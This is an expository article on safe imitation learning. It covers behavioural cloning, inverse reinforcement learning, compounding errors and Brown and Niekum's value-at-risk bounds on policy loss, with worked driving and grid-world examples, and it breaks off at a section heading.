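# Safe imitation learning from uncertain or inconsistent demonstrations

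## Learning from demonstrations, and how demonstrations go wrong

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behaviour from recordings of someone performing it. It suits tasks that people can do but cannot easily specify, such as driving through a town or lifting a patient out of bed. Nobody tells the system the goal, so gaps, mistakes and contradictions in the recordings can carry over into the learned behaviour. Safe imitation learning is the study of how to limit the resulting harm.

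### States, actions and rewards

A delivery car might have to learn the way from a depot to a hospital from twenty recorded drives. At each moment the car is in a *state*, which includes its position, its speed and what its cameras show. It takes an *action*, such as turning the wheel or braking, and moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, high for progress towards the hospital and low for mounting the kerb. The states, actions, transition probabilities, reward function and a distribution over starting states form a Markov decision process, the standard model in this field.

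The *return* of a run is the sum of its rewards. Some tasks stop after a fixed number of steps, the *horizon* H. For tasks with no fixed end, researchers multiply the reward at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that the sum stays finite. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37 per cent of its original value. A policy's expected return is its return averaged over chance. *Policy loss* is the expected return of the best policy minus that of the policy being judged, both under the same reward function, which the learner never sees in imitation learning.

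### Copying the actions or inferring the goal

Behavioural cloning uses supervised learning to fit a policy to demonstrated state-action pairs. If the policy outputs probabilities, training minimises the average of −log π(a|s) over the recorded pairs, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The penalty is large wherever the policy gave little probability to the demonstrator's action. Cloning doesn't require an explanation of why the demonstrator chose that action, but it does assume that the learner's sensors capture what the demonstrator was responding to. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) analyses cloning with an arbitrary expert, who need not be good at the task. Because cloning imitates whatever the expert does, the expert's skill limits the policy's performance, and a car trained on a driver who cuts a corner will learn to cut it too.

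Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers from demonstrations the reward function the demonstrator seems to have been pursuing. A planner then computes a policy for that reward. IRL is attractive because the reward can transfer to new situations. If roadworks close a street, a reward for arriving quickly and smoothly still ranks the detours, whereas a policy fitted to map camera images to steering angles may be of no use there.

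The price is an assumption about how the demonstrator's behaviour relates to the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, analyse the three common ones: the demonstrator is optimal, or is "Boltzmann-rational" and chooses better actions more often, or maximises return plus a bonus for randomness (the causal-entropy model). Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the Boltzmann form, in which

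P(a|s) ∝ exp(c · Q(s,a)).

Here Q(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a and acting optimally afterwards, and c expresses confidence in the demonstrator. Suppose Q is 2 for turning left at a junction and 1 for turning right. The predicted probability that the driver turns left is 73 per cent when c = 1 and over 99 per cent when c = 5. One recorded right turn is therefore weak evidence about the reward when c = 1 but strong evidence when c = 5.

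Real people fit none of these models exactly. For instance, they avoid risk and discount the future along a different curve from γ^t. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that if a method assumes an optimal demonstrator, any departure from that assumption can make the inferred reward wrong, while the Boltzmann model is robust to many kinds of departure. This is a good reason to prefer the Boltzmann model, but it may still infer the wrong reward for some drivers.

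### How small errors grow

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the cases a system encounters in use come from the same source as its training examples. Driving breaks this assumption because each action affects the next state. *Covariate shift* is the difference between the states a learned policy encounters and those in its training data.

The delivery car's drivers kept to the middle of the lane, so nearly every recorded frame shows the road from there. Like any fitted model, the cloned policy sometimes makes small errors. If it steers slightly too far left, the cameras show a view that no recording contains. In such states, a cloned policy can make arbitrary mistakes (Chang, Uehara and colleagues, 2021, *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Imitation Learning via Offline Data Without Great Coverage*). The second error may be worse than the first, and it takes the car even further from the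 recorded views.

A policy's mistakes can feed back more directly when its previous action is an input to its next decision. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost all the time, since a driver who is braking usually goes on braking. A policy that relies on this pattern scores very well on held-out recordings. On the road, if the policy brakes once by mistake, that action influences its next decision, and the car keeps braking.

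A short calculation gives the size of the effect. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step while it is on the demonstrated route, and that after its first error it is lost for the rest of the run, forfeiting one unit of reward per step. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, set out the sum. The first error falls on step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) and costs H − t + 1 units, so

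expected loss = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1), for t from 1 to H,

which is close to εH²/2 while εH is small. For an error rate of one in a thousand:

| Horizon H | Loss if each error costs one unit and no more | Loss if the first error is fatal |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 368 |

Doubling the route from 100 to 200 steps nearly quadruples the loss. By 1,000 steps, the loss is growing more slowly because a run cannot lose more than H units.

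Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, established the quadratic bound. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, stressed that the bound is tight, meaning that some problems reach it, and generalised a condition under which the loss is only linear. Let u be the most loss that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the policy's error rate is ε on the states it visits *itself*, the extra loss is at most uHε. In driving, u is small on a wide road, where a driver could straighten up within a second, but beside a canal one wrong action may add loss for the rest of the journey. Achieving a low error rate on the policy's own states usually means asking the expert what to do there, which is the idea behind the 2011 paper's algorithm, DAgger.

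### Is the quadratic growth unavoidable?

In the worst case, loss must grow quadratically with the horizon H. Rajaraman and colleagues proved that with N demonstrations and |S| states, no learner can guarantee a loss of reward below the order of |S|H²/N, even if it can query the expert as it learns. Foster and colleagues showed that this result depends heavily on policies having a separate rule for every time step. If the same rule applies at every step, the expert is deterministic, and the policy class contains the expert, then cloning with the logarithmic loss described above has a loss of reward that grows only linearly in H. In their experiments on a simulated walker and an Atari game, loss as a share of the available reward did not rise with the horizon.

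Much depends on whether the learner's policy class contains the expert. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) found that error depended strongly on the horizon when the class could not represent the expert, and suggests that this mismatch may be a more fundamental cause of compounding errors than a shortage of data. Spencer and colleagues made a similar distinction in 2021. They advise collecting plenty of data and cloning it when the class contains the expert, but no fixed set of recordings is enough when it does not and the expert leaves some states unvisited. They also found that the popular benchmarks of the time all belonged to the first, easier case, so good scores on them were poor evidence of how well a policy would drive on real roads.

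Steering angles add a further difficulty, because they are real numbers and a learner can never match them exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, argue that the results of Ross and Bagnell and of Foster and colleagues rely on measures of the gap between learner and expert that no learner can make small for deterministic experts in this setting. They prove that, for smooth, deterministic learned policies, there are problems in which the error in use grows exponentially with the horizon, not just quadratically, even though the system by itself damps out disturbances. The proof sets up two possible worlds that a learner cannot distinguish using the demonstrations, each with an expert whose corrections would destabilise the other world. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would not imitate either expert.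 Plain cloning does work if the expert data is spread widely enough over the state space. A less simple policy can also avoid the problem, for instance one that commits to a "chunk" of several actions at a time.

Roboticists had already adopted chunking because it helps, but the reasons remain in dispute. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) reports that, in its theoretical analysis, a policy that acts on delayed observations without chunks reduces compounding errors by exactly the same amount. Other explanations assume that the physical system absorbs a small error before the next chunk begins. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested this assumption on twelve simulated manipulation tasks by injecting small action errors and tracking whether the deviation grew. The results were unclear for most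 states. In the rest, the deviation grew more often than it decayed, and letting the policy replan at every step rarely turned growth into clear decay. This evidence comes from a single preprint and only from simulation.

### Four faults in demonstrations

Small errors compound into large ones. These errors have several causes, which call for different remedies. Researchers usually divide the resulting uncertainty into two kinds. *Epistemic* uncertainty comes from having too little data and shrinks as more is collected. *Aleatoric* uncertainty is variation in the data that collecting more of the same kind would not remove.

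The most obvious fault is having too few demonstrations, which causes epistemic uncertainty. None of the twenty drives included a flooded underpass, so the car has no basis for deciding what to do at one. Another twenty drives in wet weather might provide that basis.

Demonstrated actions can also be noisy, as when a driver's hand slips or a sensor logs the steering angle a few degrees out. With many recordings of the same bend, the learner can estimate the typical action well, but the spread around it remains, so this uncertainty is aleatoric. Unlike an error in the recorded action, a slip can help the learner. If it carries the car off the centre line and the driver then corrects it, the recording contains a recovery that perfect driving would never have shown, and it adds a little of the spread that Simchowitz and colleagues found valuable.

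Demonstrators sometimes contradict each other. One driver passes a parked lorry on the left and another on the right, both safely. A policy fitted by squared error averages the two paths and steers into the lorry. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, distinguishes this averaging of distinct strategies from errors in fitting. Demonstrators may also have different goals. Islam (2026), in *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments*, worked with records from tutoring software, where some students aim to learn and others to finish, and from hospitals, where a clinician's priorities change with the patient's condition. The demonstrations also varied in quality, and adding weaker ones without ranking them made the learned policies worse.

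The last fault affects IRL even when every demonstration is flawless. Ng and Russell, who introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, noted that any observed policy is optimal under a large set of reward functions. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the extreme case of a constant reward, which makes every behaviour optimal and so fits any demonstration. Rescaling a reward also leaves the best behaviour unchanged. Less trivially, if all twenty drivers took the ring road, they may have wanted to save time, use less fuel, or keep away from a school. All three rewards fit every recorded drive, but they would favour different routes if the ring road closed.

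This ambiguity does not fit neatly into either epistemic or aleatoric uncertainty. It resembles epistemic uncertainty in that the learner lacks a fact about what the drivers wanted, but epistemic uncertainty should shrink with more data, and a thousand more drives round the same ring road would not reveal that fact. It is not aleatoric either, because the drivers all took the same road, so their choices do not vary. Skalse and Abate expect this ambiguity to be irreducible in general, but other kinds of data can still reduce it. For one family of problems, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showed in 2021 that demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two discount factors, can help to identify the reward.

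Contradictory demonstrations can look like noise when the state omits the variable that explains them. If the state includes only the road, drivers who sometimes enter a bus lane and sometimes avoid it look noisy. Adding the time of day may remove this variation, because the lane is open to them only during certain hours. Whether a disagreement counts as aleatoric therefore depends on what the engineers chose to record. A method that requests more demonstrations whenever it detects uncertainty can waste an expert's time on variation that no number of demonstrations will remove.

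### What "safe" means

Authors in this field use the word for at least four properties.

The first is a bound on policy loss, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. Brown and Niekum give the example of a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients, whose owners want a high-confidence bound on this loss before anyone deploys it. Since the true reward is unknown, Brown and Niekum use Bayesian IRL to sample many rewards that fit the demonstrations, then bound a high quantile of the loss across them.

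A second group of methods gives up some average performance to make the worst few per cent of outcomes less bad. A third group has the system return control, or stop, in states unlike its training data. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) takes this approach, with a learner that can abstain part-way along a trajectory when conditions have shifted. A fourth group requires that the system never enter certain forbidden states, such as being on the pavement, which is the closest of the four to the everyday meaning of safety.

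A method can achieve one of these and fail at another. Suppose the car mounts the pavement once in a thousand runs, and this reduces the return by 50 units each time. That adds 0.05 to its expected loss, which a bound on policy loss may easily allow, even though the car breaks a rule against driving on pavements. Brown and Niekum's quantile does not reveal this either, because it is taken over possible rewards, and the loss under each reward is already an average over runs. A car that never leaves the depot satisfies the rule but has an enormous policy loss. A car that hands over control in unfamiliar states will still copy a reckless driver on a familiar road. If it responds to an unfamiliar tunnel by stopping in the fast lane, it endangers its passengers even though it is behaving as designed.

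## Bounding the loss of a learned policy with value-at-risk

To bound the hospital robot's policy loss without knowing the true reward, Brown and Niekum calculate the loss under each of several hundred plausible rewards, sort the results, and report one near the high end. The policy being evaluated can come from any source, including an engineer's hand-tuned program. The method works with very few demonstrations, but it needs a model or simulator of the environment, a list of features that the reward can depend on, and an assumption about how reliably the demonstrator picks good actions.

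### From demonstrations to a distribution over rewards

Brown and Niekum assume that the reward is a weighted sum of k features, R(s) = w · φ(s). The vector φ(s) contains the feature values for state s. For instance, one feature might be 1 if the car is in a collision and 0 if it isn't. The weights w express how much the demonstrator cares about each feature. A feature can be any function of the state, so this form is less restrictive than it looks, but somebody has to supply the features. Once the features are fixed, the k weights determine the reward function.

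Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, gives every such list a probability through Bayes' rule:

P(R|D) ∝ P(D|R) · P(R).

P(R) is the prior probability of the reward R, before anyone has looked at the demonstrations D. P(D|R) is the likelihood, meaning the probability that a demonstrator pursuing R would have acted as recorded. Their product, once normalised, is the *reward posterior*. Brown and Niekum use a uniform prior and build the likelihood from the Boltzmann model, also known as the softmax:

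P(D|R) = Π exp(c · Q(s,a)) / Σ_b exp(c · Q(s,b)).

The product runs over the recorded state-action pairs, and the sum runs over all actions b available in state s. Q is calculated for the reward R, and c is again the confidence in the demonstrator, with 0 meaning random actions. Each pair enters the product separately, so disconnected fragments of a demonstration are usable.

This likelihood disfavors a constant reward, which would fit any demonstration if the only requirement were that the demonstrator be optimal. In a grid with four possible moves, a constant reward makes all four equally good, so each recorded move has probability 1/4. A reward that makes the recorded moves clearly the best gives each a probability near 1, so its likelihood is far higher when these probabilities are multiplied over a hundred moves.

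Doubling all the weights doubles every loss but leaves the best policy unchanged, so a bound on the loss has no meaning until the scale is fixed. Brown and Niekum fix it by requiring the absolute values of the weights to sum to 1 (an L1 norm of 1). This also gives c a definite meaning. Since c multiplies Q, doubling unrestricted weights would affect the likelihood in the same way as doubling c.

The posterior has no simple formula, so the method samples from it by Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The sampler takes a random walk through the weight vectors and spends time in each region in proportion to its posterior probability. In the grid experiments below, each proposal moves 0.01 of weight between pairs of features while keeping the norm at 1. The program then finds the best policy for the proposed reward, computes the likelihood, and compares it with the current one. It always accepts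 a more probable reward, and accepts a less probable one with a probability equal to the ratio of its probability to the current reward's. Brown and Niekum ran 10,000 steps, discarded the first 100 and kept every twentieth step after that, which leaves 495 rewards. Solving a planning problem at every step is slow, and later researchers have looked for faster samplers.

They also deleted repeated state-action pairs, because they found that very frequent pairs could distort the likelihood. This discards some evidence about mistakes. For example, if a driver turned left at a junction nine times and right once by accident, only one turn in each direction remains.

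### The loss under each reward

For each sampled reward, the program computes the policy loss, which Brown and Niekum call the expected value difference:

EVD(π, R) = V*(R) − V^π(R),

where V*(R) is the expected return of the best policy for R and V^π(R) is that of the policy under judgement. Suppose the ring road closes and the delivery car's policy takes it through the town, a trip of 10 minutes that includes 6 minutes near a school. A detour takes 14 minutes and avoids the school. The reward is minus a weighted sum of minutes driven and minutes near the school. Three possible rewards, all consistent with the recorded drives round the ring road, give very different losses:

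| Weight on driving time | Weight on time near the school | Return through the town | Return by the detour | Loss of the town policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | −9.6 | −12.6 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −8.0 | −7.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −6.8 | −2.8 | 4.0 |

A real run of the method produces hundreds of such rows. Brown (2020) points out in *Safe and Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that each row takes little extra work. The sampler has already found V*(R) while computing the likelihood. The other term is w · μ(π), where μ(π) holds the policy's *feature counts*, the expected discounted total of each feature over a run of the policy. These don't depend on the reward, so the program computes them once. For the town route, they are 10 minutes of driving and 6 minutes near the school.

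The α-VaR of the loss is the smallest value that the loss stays at or below with posterior probability at least α. If the three rewards in the table were the only candidates and the last had a posterior probability of 10 per cent, the 0.95-VaR would be 4.0. If the last reward had a probability of 3 per cent, the 0.95-VaR would be at most 1.0, and would not change even if the loss in the last row were 400. Conditional value-at-risk, which averages the worst 5 per cent of losses, would increase in that case, and Brown and Niekum note that it could replace VaR in the method.

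### Which of the sorted losses to report

With 1,000 sampled losses in ascending order, the obvious estimate of the 0.95-VaR is the 950th. Chance alone could easily make this too low, so Brown and Niekum go further up the list, to a rank k at which the loss is at or above the true VaR with probability at least 1 − δ. They rely on a fact that holds whatever the distribution of losses looks like, as long as it is continuous: each independent sample falls below the α-VaR with probability α. The number of samples below the VaR therefore follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads from N tosses of a biased coin. They approximate it with a normal distribution and obtain

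k = ⌈Nα + z√(Nα(1 − α)) − ½⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up and z is the standard normal quantile at 1 − δ, which is 1.645 for δ = 0.05. With N = 1,000 and α = 0.95,

k = ⌈950 + 1.645 × 6.89 − 0.5⌉ = ⌈960.84⌉ = 961.

Rank 961 is one too low. The k-th loss is at or above the VaR exactly when at most k − 1 samples fall below the VaR, but the sum in Brown and Niekum's derivation includes k. An exact binomial calculation gives a confidence of 94.0 per cent for rank 961 and 95.7 per cent for rank 962, so 962 is the lowest rank that meets the 95 per cent target. The error comes from the extra term in the sum, not from the normal approximation. If the sum stops at k − 1, the −½ in the formula becomes +½, and the same approximation gives ⌈961.84⌉ = 962.

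Brown fixed the derivation in 2020 and replaced the approximation with the exact binomial distribution. But his final formula still sets the rank k to the binomial quantile, 961. That quantile is the number of samples allowed to fall below the VaR, so k should be 962.

Moving one place in a sorted list of a thousand losses hardly changes the reported loss, but the formula is more misleading when samples are scarce. The largest of N independent losses is at or above the 0.95-VaR with probability 1 − 0.95^N, which first reaches 95 per cent at N = 59. With fewer samples, no rank gives a 95 per cent bound. Yet for N = 30 the published formula returns rank 30, which bounds the 0.95-VaR with only 78.5 per cent confidence. A 95 per cent bound on the 0.99-VaR requires at least 299 samples.

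The 495 samples in the grid experiments pass both thresholds if they are independent, but successive positions of a random walk are correlated. In *Toward Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Robot Learning from Demonstration*, Brown and Niekum (2017) acknowledge that they assume independence. They keep only every twentieth step to reduce the correlation, but some may remain. If the 495 samples carried only as much information as 50 independent ones, even the largest sampled loss would bound the value-at-risk with about 92 per cent confidence. Brown and Niekum also give an upper limit on the error of the normal approximation, 0.7655/√(Nα(1 − α)). For 1,000 samples this is 11 percentage points, too large to support a claim of 95 per cent confidence, so the exact binomial is the better choice.

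### Comparison with bounds that ignore likelihood

A simpler bound uses only how often the demonstrator and the policy encounter each feature. If the demonstrator is optimal and has feature counts μ*, the policy's loss is w · (μ* − μ(π)). With the absolute weights summing to 1, this loss is largest when all the weight falls on the feature whose counts differ most. The *worst-case feature-count bound* is the size of that difference, with μ* estimated by averaging over the recorded demonstrations. It needs no softmax or sampler, but it does need an optimal demonstrator and enough complete demonstrations to estimate the averages. The reward that produces the worst case may also be implausible given the demonstrations.

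Brown and Niekum compared the VaR and feature-count bounds on 200 random 9×9 grid worlds. Each cell had one of eight terrain features, and a move went in the intended direction 70 per cent of the time and sideways otherwise. They drew the true reward weights at random, generated optimal demonstrations of 100 steps each, and set c to 100 because the demonstrator made no mistakes. They evaluated the optimal policy for the most probable reward. The feature-count bound was never below the true loss. The VaR bounds were also highly accurate and were much tighter, even after a handful of demonstrations.

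One experiment tested whether the bounds were accurate only for good policies by replacing the optimal policy's action with a wrong one in up to 64 of the 81 cells. After one demonstration, the bounds became less accurate as the policy got worse, except for the very cautious 0.99-VaR bound. After nine demonstrations, the bounds still held in over 95 per cent of trials, even for a policy that was wrong in more than three-quarters of the cells.

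They then compared their method with a published guarantee. Syed and Schapire had proved how many demonstrations are enough for certain IRL algorithms to come within a given distance of the demonstrator's performance. Brown and Niekum turned this result round to get a bound on the loss for a fixed number of demonstrations, and applied both methods to a policy from one of the algorithms it covers:

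| 95 per cent confidence bound | 1 demonstration | 5 demonstrations | 9 demonstrations | Share of trials in which it held |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95-VaR | 0.9372 | 0.2532 | 0.1328 | 98% |
| 0.99-VaR | 1.1428 | 0.2937 | 0.1535 | 100% |
| Syed and Schapire | 142.59 | 63.77 | 47.53 | 100% |

The paper calculates that the Syed and Schapire bound would need 23,146 demonstrations to reach the 0.9372 that the VaR method achieved with one. The text describes the VaR figures as average bound errors (the bound minus the true loss), but the caption calls them bounds. If they are errors, the bounds themselves are somewhat higher.

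No policy in these grids can lose more than 10. The absolute values of the reward weights sum to 1 and each cell has one feature, so the rewards of two cells differ by at most 1, and with γ = 0.9 the discount factors sum to 10. Bounds of 142.59 and 47.53 therefore rule out no possible loss, whereas a bound of 0.94 rules out nine-tenths of the range.

The printed figures for Syed and Schapire do not follow from the formula that Brown and Niekum give in their appendix,

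ε = (3/(1 − γ)) · √((2/m) · log(2k/δ)),

where m is the number of demonstrations and k is here the number of features. Using γ = 0.9, k = 8 and δ = 0.05, it gives 101.9 for one demonstration, and about 11,800 demonstrations to reach 0.9372. The advantage in data is about half as large as reported but still enormous.

Most of that advantage comes from stronger assumptions. Syed and Schapire's guarantee holds whatever the true weights are and requires no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses actions. The VaR method assumes a softmax demonstrator, so it can use every recorded choice, including the alternatives the demonstrator rejected, as evidence about the weights. The grid worlds also favored the VaR method, because the true weights came from the same uniform distribution that served as the prior, and the program had the exact features and transition probabilities. These tests show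 that the calculation works when its assumptions are true or nearly true.

### Ranking three drivers

The bound can also be used to compare policies, which is less demanding because only the order matters. Brown and Niekum built a driving simulator in which a car overtakes slower traffic on a three-lane highway and can run off the road on either side. The reward had six features, one for each lane, one for each off-road strip, and one for collisions. In the single demonstration, which lasted 100 steps, the driver changed lanes at random but never crashed or left the road.

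They judged three policies against it. "Right-safe" avoids other cars and prefers the right lane. "On-road" stays on the highway but ignores the traffic. "Nasty" stays on the highway and tries to hit other cars. The results, averaged over 20 repetitions, were:

| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature-count bound | Rank by that bound | 0.95-VaR bound | Rank by VaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-safe | 0 | 5.51 | 3 | 0.85 | 1 |
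| On-road | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Nasty | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2 | 2.44 | 3 |

The feature-count bound ranks right-safe, the only safe policy, last. A car that never leaves the right lane has a discounted count of 10 for that lane, while a driver who splits the time evenly between three lanes has 3.3. The gap of 6.7 is similar in size to right-safe's bound of 5.51. Collisions are less frequent than lane use, so they produce smaller gaps, and a policy that crashes while changing lanes at random has feature counts closer to the demonstrator's. The bound has to hold even if the demonstrator cares only about avoiding the right lane. The softmax likelihood makes that reward improbable, because a driver indifferent to collisions would have had no reason to keep steering around other cars.

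The VaR ranking is correct, but the values for right-safe and on-road are close (0.85 and 1.09), and the published table does not show how much the figures varied between repetitions. The demonstration and all three policies came from reinforcement learning on hand-written rewards, not from human drivers.

### Overestimating the demonstrator

Brown and Niekum also used the grid worlds to test what happens when c is wrong. This time the demonstrator took an optimal action 80 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. For values of c above 1 and up to 10, the 0.95-VaR bound was highly accurate and still tighter than the feature-count bound. With c = 50 it was even tighter, but often below the true loss. Earlier researchers had used values between 25 and 500 for expert demonstrators, so following their practice could easily have made the bound unsafe here.

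The softmax formula shows why. Suppose a particular wrong move costs 0.2 units of return. With c = 10, the predicted frequency of that move is about 14 per cent of the best move's, but with c = 50 it is only about one in 22,000. The demonstrator in this test makes any given wrong move about 6 per cent as often as the best move, assuming that only one of the four is optimal. With c = 50, such mistakes are almost impossible under the true reward, so the posterior shifts towards rewards that make them look deliberate. Brown and Niekum describe this as overfitting to the noise, and it leads the program to measure the policy's loss against the wrong rewards with high confidence.

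No value of c describes this demonstrator exactly, because a softmax demonstrator makes small mistakes often and serious ones rarely, whereas random actions don't depend on how serious a mistake is. The bound still held despite this mismatch for c up to 10. On this evidence, an engineer who is unsure about a demonstrator should choose a low value. Setting c too low loosens the bound and may lead to unnecessary demonstrations, but setting it too high can make a bad policy look good.

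### What the 95 per cent refers to

The claim "a 95 per cent confidence bound on the 0.95-VaR" contains two probabilities. The 95 per cent is 1 − δ, which covers only the random error from sampling the reward posterior. The 0.95 is α, a share of that posterior. Drawing ten times as many samples would lower the right rank from 962 in 1,000 to 9,537 in 10,000 and bring the reported loss closer to the VaR, but it would not correct a posterior built on a wrong c. The demonstrator has one true reward, so the policy's loss under it is a single number, and the claim that this number is probably below the bound depends entirely on the posterior.

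The uniform prior influences the bound, even though Brown and Niekum chose it to avoid favouring any particular reward. In the driving task, a reward that puts more weight on avoiding collisions than on everything else combined has a collision weight below −0.5. Many people would say that such a reward describes ordinary driving, but when the six weights are uniform over all vectors with an L1 norm of 1, its prior probability is only ½ × (½)^5, or 1 in 64. The demonstrations can raise this probability, but if they are few and uninformative, such a reward may remain in the 5 per cent of cases that a 0.95-VaR leaves out. Brown used flat priors in all these experiments and lists the effect of stronger ones as an open question.

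A missing feature is a worse problem, because more data cannot fix it. Without the collision feature in the driving task, no reward under consideration would depend on whether the car crashes. The nasty policy could then receive a low bound on its loss, with a stated confidence of 95 per cent, if it used the lanes in the right proportions. Brown says that recognising when the features are inadequate is a hard problem with very few proposed solutions. He also warns that these bounds reflect the learner's own beliefs, so they may not match what a person would consider safe.

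Finally, Brown and Niekum noticed that the softmax tends to give a higher likelihood to "shaped" rewards, which provide reward along the way, than to sparse ones, which provide it only at the goal. Even when two such rewards have exactly the same best policy, the shaped one may create larger gaps in Q between the right action and the wrong ones at each step, and larger gaps mean a higher likelihood. If the true reward is sparse, the sampler may draw few samples near it. Brown and Niekum suggest looking for a likelihood that gives nearly equal weight to all rewards with the same best policy.

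### Learning c, or changing the model of the demonstrator

Brown and Niekum acknowledge that their bound depends on an appropriate range for c, and they left the tuning to future work. They pointed to Zheng, Liu and Ni, who estimated the parameter in 2014 from a large number of demonstrations of varying quality. Brown says this approach can identify bad demonstrations only if most of the others come from an expert. It is also unclear how well it would work with a few demonstrations of similar quality.

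Brown added a more direct option from Bobu and colleagues, who in 2018 inferred c together with the reward. Here, each sample would consist of a weight vector and a value of c, and mistakes in the demonstrations would make high values of c less probable. The VaR would then include uncertainty about the demonstrator's skill. But one or two demonstrations provide little evidence about that skill, so the VaR would depend heavily on the prior for c. Brown turned instead to people's rankings of demonstrations, partly because his bounds got worse with poor demonstrators unless c was well tuned.

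The softmax can also be replaced. The sorting and ranking steps need only samples of the loss, and *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019), which uses the bound to choose questions for the demonstrator, notes that they work with any reward posterior. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that Bayesian IRL in general can use a different model of the expert by changing the likelihood, and can be extended to a model that is only partly known. However, a better model is hard to find. Brown cites a 2019 attempt by Shah and colleagues to learn demonstrators' biases from data. It needed a lot of training on tasks with known rewards, and could still do worse than the Boltzmann (softmax) assumption even when the demonstrators behaved very differently from it.

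Researchers still use the softmax, including in *Walking the Values* and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The second paper also assumes that the expert's actions are independent given the Q-values, as Brown and Niekum do when they multiply probabilities. But a driver who misreads one road sign may take five wrong turns as a result, and multiplying the probabilities would treat those turns as five separate pieces of evidence about what the driver wants.

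Some recent work studies demonstrators whom the standard softmax model describes badly. That model uses a Q-function that assumes optimal behaviour after the current action. A driver may avoid a fast road beside a canal because she knows she sometimes makes mistakes, but a learner using the model will infer that she dislikes something about the road. Skalse and Abate explain that the causal-entropy model roughly captures this kind of caution, because a demonstrator in that model is less likely to choose a plan that is very sensitive to mistakes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) drops another assumption of the usual Q-function, that the discount factor is fixed.

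A demonstrator may also still be learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) models someone who follows the softmax at every step but uses an estimate of the reward that improves over time. In the simplest version, without states, the total error in this estimate over T steps grows no faster than T^α, with α between 0 and 1 (a different α from the one in VaR). If α is one half, taking a hundred times as many steps raises the bound on total error only tenfold, so the bound on average error per step falls to a tenth. The standard likelihood treats a trainee's first and hundredth attempts as equally good evidence of what the trainee wants. A posterior based on this newer model would have to give more weight to the later attempts.

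## Using risk bounds to ask for demonstrations and to decide when there are enough

Brown and Niekum designed their bound to judge a finished policy. During training, the robot can use the same calculation to find where another demonstration would help most and to decide when it has enough. Both uses require a posterior that takes little computation to update after each new demonstration, and both are unreliable if the posterior is wrong.

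### Asking where the possible loss is largest

*Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* computes a separate VaR for each state. In every round, the robot samples rewards from the posterior and finds the best policy π for the most probable one. For each state s in which a run could start, and each sampled reward R, it then computes

Z(s, R) = V*_R(s) − V^π_R(s),

the policy loss for runs that start in s. Sorting the values of Z for one state gives a bound on the VaR there. The robot asks the demonstrator what to do in the state with the highest VaR, adds the answer to the demonstrations, and repeats the process until the highest VaR falls below a threshold ε.

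An older method, from Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), picks the state where the best action is most uncertain under the posterior, even if a wrong action there would do little harm. The paper compares it with the risk-aware method, ActiveVaR, on a small grid where every path from the rightmost cells crosses blue ground, so how the demonstrator values blue makes no difference there. Both methods first queried the same cell on that side. The older method then chose another cell beside blue ground, while ActiveVaR chose one beside yellow ground. On 8×8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced the policy's loss faster than the older method or random queries.

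In another version, the robot shows the demonstrator a run that starts from the highest-VaR state, and the demonstrator marks the good and bad stretches. ARC, an earlier method that chooses runs by how much information about the reward they are expected to give, learned more from each query than ActiveVaR. But one round of ARC took 866 seconds, while ActiveVaR took 0.01. The paper's conclusion describes this saving as three orders of magnitude, but the timings differ by nearly five. ActiveVaR was only slightly better than random queries in this test, probably because the features were so dense that almost any query was informative. In a sparser grid, random queries needed about three and a half times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

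The evidence from the driving experiment is weaker. The researchers used a keyboard to drive a simulated car along a three-lane highway, and as they added demonstrations, the queries moved towards rare situations that the recordings had missed. They reported no error figures and no baseline.

In the last test, the robot learned to set a table: to place a vase in the centre, clear of four other objects, and to put a spoon in a bowl among six distractors. Its loss was the distance between the position it chose and the best position under each sampled reward. For each query, it generated 50 random layouts and asked for a demonstration on the one with the highest 0.95-VaR. Over 100 trials, these queries led to smaller errors than random ones, and the VaR stayed above the actual worst error. The demonstrations were synthetic, so they contained none of the mistakes a person might make.

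### Choosing a threshold

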